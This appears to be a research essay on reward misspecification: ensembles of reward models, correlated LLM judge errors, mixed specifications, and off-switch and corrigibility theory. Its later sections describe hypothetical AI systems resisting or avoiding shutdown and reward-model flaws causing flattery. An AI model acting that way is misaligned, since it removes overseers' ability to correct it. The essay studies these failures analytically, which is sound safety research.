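*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reward models can bring us as close as we like to the results of a perfect reward. The proof applies to a language model trained with a penalty for departing from its reference policy. The expected gap between the true reward this model receives and what it would receive under a perfect reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n or faster, where n is the number of reward models. Using four times as many reward models therefore halves the upper bound on the gap.

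The theorem requires the reward models to be independent samples from the same source. Their scores must stay within fixed limits and, when averaged over all possible samples, must equal the true reward.

This last condition is difficult to meet. Training runs that start from different random numbers can be independent, but if they use the same preference data, they can all inherit its errors. Averaging more runs then brings us closer to the average result of training on that data, including those errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

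For example, suppose the shared error is typically 3 points and each model's individual error is typically 4. The typical error of an average of n models is then √(9 + 16/n), which is 5 points for one model, 3.6 for four and 3.2 for sixteen. It never falls below 3, and the first few models remove most of the error that averaging can remove.

The same paper shows why even a small remaining error in the reward can be a problem. The error affects the trained model more when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is weaker. Weakening this penalty because an ensemble seems reliable could therefore cancel some of the ensemble's benefit.

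### Mistakes that language models share

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

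Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more similar errors, but this explained only a small part of the agreement. On the second set of questions, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a design about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) independently found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

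Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option can be much more tempting than the others and an answer key can be wrong. This wouldn't make the models any more useful as checks on one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grading model scored too high, because the wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

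Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each pair. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

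All nine models were wrong on 51 of the examples, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In many of these cases, the models claimed a contradiction where people saw none. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, so a unanimous verdict from the models was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

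The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, while Kohli estimates that the same judges would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. Established methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

This doesn't mean we should rely on one judge. Kohli picked the best judge by using the correct answers, which we usually don't have when we need a panel. When Afrin and Shihab chose their best judge on separate examples, it did slightly worse than the average of all five, although the difference could have been due to chance.

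Human annotators made less similar errors than the models did. Kohli estimates their effective number at 4.0 to 5.8 across the three datasets. A panel of judges with the models' average correlations could not reach that, however large it was. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answers were the majority opinion of human annotators.

### Different kinds of specification

These studies mostly vary one kind of specification. The reward models differ in their random starting points, training speeds or designs, but all learn from people's preferences between answers. The judges in Kohli's panel come from different companies, but all are language models given the same task and instructions. We can't infer from high correlations within such groups how often a written rule, a demonstration and a comparison fail together.

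There are good reasons to expect failures to be less correlated between different kinds of specification. A designer who forgets to mention a vase in a written reward may still steer around it when demonstrating the task, and a clumsy joystick can spoil demonstrations but has no effect on comparisons. A program that checks answers against a known solution doesn't give higher scores to flattering answers, as human raters may.

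When several kinds of specification depend on the same person's beliefs, they can share that person's mistakes. Suppose a homeowner doesn't know that her floor polish is harming her cat. Her written reward function gives points for shiny floors, her demonstrations use the polish, she prefers the shinier floor in every comparison, and the state of her house suggests that she values shiny floors. These sources all agree, and a robot kept close to her habits will go on using the polish. An air sensor might reveal the problem, since its readings don't depend on her beliefs, but someone would have to think to install one.

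Some of the experiments described earlier mix kinds of feedback, but Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues both simulated it. Baur and colleagues also put the fault in only one type at a time, so their tests show what happens when one source fails and the others don't, which is the favourable case for mixing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues combined an exact check of mathematics answers with a written rule about length. The length rule worked better when it applied only to correct answers, so a reliable check may be more useful as a condition on other rewards than as another term in a sum. But the length rule wasn't meant to measure correctness, so we can't learn from this experiment whether two attempts to specify the same thing would fail together.

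Afrin and Shihab came closer. They tried to use an exact checker and a learned judge as their two outside measures of quality, to calculate a guaranteed limit on the judges' errors from 80 pairs of answers. The calculation was valid, but the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a tight one would require about 100,000 pairs. They also needed problems with exact answers, which Alice's breakfast doesn't have.

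### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether mixing different kinds of specification helps, researchers would need a task where they can determine the true quality of a result with enough effort, but keep that information out of training. Programming is a good candidate because specialists can audit finished programs for security flaws that ordinary users don't notice.

Several groups of people would each produce the same four specifications: written scoring rules, comparisons between programs, example programs to imitate and automatic tests. The researchers would score one large set of programs with every specification, compare the scores with the audits, and calculate the correlation between errors for three types of pair:

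- the same kind of specification from different people
- different kinds from the same people
- different kinds from different people

If the first correlation is high and the second is low, most errors come from the method, and mixing kinds will help. If the second is also high, people's own misunderstandings carry over from one kind to the next, and asking different people would be better. If the third is high too, the sources share errors that neither change removes.

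Suppose there are m kinds of specification with n sources of each, and write ρ_w for the correlation within a kind and ρ_b for the correlation between kinds. The effective number is then:

mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_w + (m − 1)nρ_b)

If the correlation is 0.5 between sources of the same kind (ρ_w) and 0.1 between sources of different kinds (ρ_b), ten sources of one kind are equivalent to 1.8 independent sources, five of each of two kinds to 2.9, and two of each of five kinds to 4.3. If both correlations are 0.5, all three collections are equivalent to 1.8 independent sources.

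Correlations on ordinary programs wouldn't be enough, because training searches for unusual ones that score well. The researchers would also train systems against the best single source, a group of sources of one kind, and a mixed group, with the same total human effort behind each. As training continued, the auditors would check samples of the programs that every source approved. The researchers would have to train with an averaging rule and a veto separately, because one accurate source can block a bad program under a veto but may be outweighed by the others in an average.

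Planting some errors on purpose would help. For instance, the researchers could include a software library with a security flaw without telling any of the participants. If the mixed group caught this flaw as rarely as the single-kind group did, that would support johnswentworth's objection, at least for failures of this type. The researchers could also plant errors in only one kind of specification, such as a bug in the automatic tests, to confirm that the mixed group can catch the errors it is supposed to catch.

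Measuring rare joint failures would take many audits. Even if the researchers audited 3,000 independently chosen programs that every source had approved and found them all safe, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 such programs is unsafe. They would also have to repeat the audits after further training, because a system that has learned to exploit a gap shared by the sources no longer produces the same programs.

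## Is a mixture only another single specification?

Even if Alice's sources fail in different cases, her assistant still has to combine them to choose what to do. Once somebody has fixed the candidate objectives, their weights and the aggregation rule, every option has a single score. The mixture is then a single specification, which may be wrong, and a powerful optimiser can exploit its flaws.

For linear rewards this is simple algebra. If two candidates give the features f weights θ₁ and θ₂, and the assistant gives the candidates weights w₁ and w₂, then:

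w₁(θ₁·f) + w₂(θ₂·f) = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂)·f

A weighted average of reward functions is itself an ordinary reward function. Suppose the speed objective gives −1 for each dollar and −9 for each hour, and the price objective gives −9 for each dollar and −1 for each hour. With equal weights, they average to −5 for each dollar and −5 for each hour. An assistant that maximises this average books the same flights as one whose designer wrote those numbers directly. Maximin and Nash bargaining don't reduce to a weighted sum, but they also give each option one score, so the objection that a mixture is only another single specification applies to them too.

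In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski makes this objection. He asks why an average of several almost-right proxies would be safe to optimise if optimising just one is dangerous. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he suspects that it would eventually fail about as badly.

Demski also thinks that a mixture gives the system only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose ten candidates have equal weights and one of them is right. A plan that gains 2 points under each of the nine wrong candidates and loses 10 under the right one scores 0.1 × (18 − 10) = 0.8, so the system chooses it over doing nothing. A candidate's weight determines how much its losses count against other candidates' gains, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the results. He argues that, in the worst case, only a candidate with more than half the weight is sure to have any influence.

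### Splitting one unit of resource

Whether a mixture neglects its less likely candidates depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose a robot has one unit of resource to divide between two candidates with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. It gives x to the first and 1 − x to the second. If value is linear, the total is:

0.51x + 0.49(1 − x) = 0.49 + 0.02x

This is largest when x is 1, so the first candidate gets everything and the second gets nothing. If value grows as the square root of the resource, the robot instead maximises:

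0.51√x + 0.49√(1 − x)

At the best split, a little more resource adds the same amount to the mixture whichever candidate it goes to. This happens when x/(1 − x) = (0.51/0.49)², so x is about 0.52. The first candidate reaches √0.52, or 72% of its maximum, and the second reaches √0.48, or 69%. The robot therefore achieves at least 69% of what it could have, whichever candidate is right. The mixture is still a single objective, but maximising it no longer produces a very low score on either candidate.

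Stuart Armstrong bases a general argument on this effect in *When Goodharting is optimal*. His robot can stand on a left or a right square, and is 50.1% sure that people want it on the left. If each turn is worth the same, it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong defends this behaviour because, before anyone knew which square was more likely, staying on the likelier one would have had a higher expected reward under both candidate reward functions than walking back and forth, which wastes turns in between.

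He thinks such behaviour worries us because we know something about our values that the reward leaves out. A universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both. If we add even mild diminishing returns, so that the nth turn on a square is worth 1/(ln n + 1), the robot keeps returning to both squares as long as neither has a probability of zero.

The robot may not go back very often, though. If we ignore travel time and discounting, a robot that is 90% sure of the left square spends about 3,000 turns there before it first tries the right one, and a robot that is 99% sure spends about 10⁴². Steeper returns help, but they protect each candidate less as the number of candidates grows. With square-root returns and 100 equally weighted candidates competing for the same resource, each reaches only 10% of its maximum.

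### What the argument assumes

Armstrong gives four conditions. The robot has to average over the candidates instead of following the most likely one, put them on a common scale, and include any diminishing returns in the calculation. The set also has to contain an ideal reward whose probability isn't unfairly low. He considers the last condition the hardest to meet, because methods that favour simple rewards give lower probabilities to complicated ones.

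The shape of the returns matters too. A commenter worried that candidates with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average, and Armstrong suggested putting the candidates on a common scale. That only partly solves the problem. If the first candidate in the example above has linear returns and the second has square-root returns, the first still gets 77% of the resource, even though both have a maximum of 1.

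An earlier model by Armstrong, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, shows what an agent can lose by being cautious. The agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 things, and investing x units in a thing gives it a value of √x. The agent knows that people care about five of these things and about 100 of the others, but not which 100. If it considers only the five, it invests 200 units in each, giving each a value of about 14 and leaving everything else at 0. If it maximises the expected average value of everything people care about, it invests about 67 units in each of the five and about 0.67 in each of the others.

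Armstrong then makes some of the uncertain things 40 times as hard to improve, and the agent almost entirely neglects them. To prevent this, he replaces the average with the minimum, so that the outcome is rated by the lowest value among the things people care about. Once 40 things are hard to improve, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent has to improve everything together. It no longer neglects anything, but everything reaches a value of only about 0.6, including the five things people definitely want. Somebody also has to list all 1,005 things in advance and know whether people want more or less of each.

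In reply to Demski, Armstrong pointed out that a candidate needs more than half the weight only if its value is roughly linear in resources. He also defines the right objective as the result of his synthesis procedure, so a large enough set must contain it. Demski agreed that extra assumptions could help. For instance, candidates inferred from the same data should agree about a lot, which would make it harder to satisfy most of them while failing one badly. But he preferred methods that don't require the right objective to be in the set, partly because he doubts that people have exact utility functions. He also likes quantilisers because they can optimise harder when the objective is more certain.

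### When every candidate leaves something out

Diminishing returns protect only the things included in at least one candidate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose proxy includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

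Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this is disastrous. First, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below it if the attribute can fall far enough. The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it mentions, so averaging twenty such proxies doesn't help if they all omit the same attribute.

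For example, suppose Alice's assistant divides one unit of effort between price, speed and her sleep, and each is worth the natural logarithm of its share. With equal shares, the total is −3.3. Neither of her objectives includes sleep, so the assistant moves effort away from sleep. When price and speed have 49.5% each and sleep has 1%, price and speed together have gained 0.8 points, but the total has fallen to −6.0. Moving the last 1% from sleep to price and speed adds at most 0.02 points to their value, while the value of her sleep falls without limit.

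Diminishing returns protected both candidates in Armstrong's argument, but here they make the omission worse. The assistant gains less from each further improvement in price or speed, while each further cut to her sleep hurts her more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy their first condition.

A small weight on sleep would prevent the disaster. If one candidate specification mentions sleep, and the mixture gives sleep 1% of the total weight, the assistant puts no more than 1% of its effort into it. This is a good reason to mix candidates that cover different things, even if nobody knows the right weights.

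*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) covers proxies that are wrong but don't necessarily omit anything. It proves that any amount of misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. But the proxy in the proof is contrived, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that meet a strict standard are probably well aligned.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that a person keep updating the proxy while the robot leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. The world can then reach the best possible state, but each update has to include the attributes on which a unit of resource currently does the most and the least good. Leaving a large, unknown set of attributes alone is hard, and the robot also has to let the person make the updates.

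### Staying open to correction

In the algebra at the start of this section, the weights were fixed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot can replace several possible rewards with their average only if it can't learn more about them. If it can learn, a robot with a mixture may behave quite differently from one with a single objective, because it has a reason to let people correct it.

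In their game, the robot has an action in mind that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Its incentive to wait is:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. If she is rational, she allows it only when it is good for her, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and will avoid waiting if she might make the wrong choice.

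Suppose the assistant thinks a non-refundable booking has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to Alice and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Booking immediately is worth 2 points on average. If the assistant waits for Alice to decide and she is always right, the average is 6, because she gets 10 points 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. If she is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than booking if e is below 40%. Since booking immediately has a 40% chance of being wrong, the assistant in this example should defer if Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is.

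Waiting can be better than both of the other options only if the person's choice carries information, which a random press of the switch would not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference isn't always right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Later papers examine these conditions more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee deference, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

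The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown, even when helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange limited information can make the AI defer less, because the exchange may make new strategies possible.

### Fully updated deference

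Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty gives a robot only a temporary reason to defer, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the disagreement over this problem as one between his organisation, MIRI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group run by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

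Alice's assistant defers to her because she knows something it doesn't, which also gives it a reason to learn what she knows. Suppose it asks enough questions to become 99% sure that the booking is good for her. Booking immediately is then worth 9.8 points, and waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. Once the assistant has learned everything it can, any remaining uncertainty acts like a fixed set of weights, so the assistant again has a single objective. A capable system could foresee this and resist being switched off now so that it can later act on what it expects to learn.

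Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw if the robot has learned the right thing. They write that a robot with precise knowledge of a person's preferences should take steps to prevent her mistakes. Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to write a prior that will lead a robot to the right conclusion. In an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, people program an AI to optimise their preferences, and it decides to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure which colour they prefer, but finding out won't make it doubt the paperclips.

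### Uncertain about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have this effect. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50.

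In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The robot then values the risky action at either 2 points or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action looks better either way, so nothing the human says changes its decision, not even an instruction to shut down. When θ is 1, which happens in half of these cases, the human loses 50 points. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the human can gain even when everything goes well.

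If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown commands, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 points on average. But the problem returns if the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that people can check separately, along with a system that has no incentive to remove it, so that deference depends on a few lines of code being correct rather than the entire prior.

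A mixture of price and speed can mislead Alice's assistant in a similar way. If she cancels a flight because it is overnight, the assistant can only attribute the cancellation to the flight's price or duration. It changes the weights and may book another overnight flight. After several cancellations that fit neither objective, it may conclude that she often presses the button by mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

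### Deference since 2025

Two papers from early 2025 support the basic result and show its limits. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) adds an adversary to the game and finds that any uncertainty about the payoffs still favours asking a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only partly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. This doesn't show that uncertainty is sufficient, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes deference as depending on both well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

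*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate parts: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights differ so much that the parts form a strict order of priority. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a version of the off-switch game with private information. The weighted parts still form a single objective, but deference no longer depends on the agent being unsure about its task.

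*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining methods. Under non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for losing another. Incomplete preferences leave some outcomes, like Raiffa's two jobs, unranked.

Elliott Thornley proposes giving an agent incomplete preferences so that it is neutral between running for a longer or shorter time. This wouldn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the theorem behind this work. Under Thornley's assumptions, if an agent prefers some prospect in which nobody presses the shutdown button to one in which somebody does, it will reliably prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

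### Who sets the weights?

Even an assistant that defers to Alice needs weights to act on in the meantime. Putting probabilities on several possible sets of weights doesn't avoid the choice if the assistant maximises the average over them. If it thinks the weight on price is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, it behaves as if the weight were 0.5. Somebody also has to choose those probabilities, which raises the same problem as choosing the weights.

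One defence is that the exact weights may matter less than the choice of a single objective. The example with one unit of resource supports this when returns diminish:

| Weight on the first candidate | Share it gets if value is linear | Share it gets with square-root returns | Worse-off candidate's result with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 31% | 55% of its maximum |
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% | 69% |
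| 0.51 | 100% | 52% | 69% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 99% | 11% |

With square-root returns, any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives both candidates at least 55% of their maximum, while following only one gives the other nothing. Similarly, Alice's assistant books flight B whether the speed objective has a probability of 15% or 55%.

But a small weight on a bad candidate can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a step towards the goal can do this, as with the agent that stayed at an unpleasant step instead of going for the prize. A mixture has the same flaw if it gives 95% of the weight to the true reward and 5% to a candidate that scores the step as highly as the prize, because the step then earns about a twentieth as much as the prize.

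Results from language models also vary. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that halving the weight on answer length made little difference to a mathematics model, but OpenAI thought weakening its primary reward signal was partly why GPT-4o flattered people.

Researchers could test the defence on a task where they know the true score but keep it out of training. They would build perhaps five candidate objectives from different sources, put them on a common scale and train a system on each. They would then train another hundred systems on randomly weighted mixtures of the five, with the same amount of optimisation, and compare the spread of true scores in the two groups. If even the worst few mixtures did better than a typical single objective, roughly chosen weights would be good enough. If the mixtures varied as much as the single objectives, choosing weights would be as risky as choosing one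 objective.

The researchers would need to repeat this with stronger optimisation, for example by relaxing the penalty for leaving a reference policy. The mixtures' advantage should shrink as optimisation gets stronger if Demski is right, but should last if Armstrong is right, provided that the candidates cover what matters and include the right diminishing returns. The researchers could also remove one important feature from every candidate to see whether any choice of weights still gives good results.
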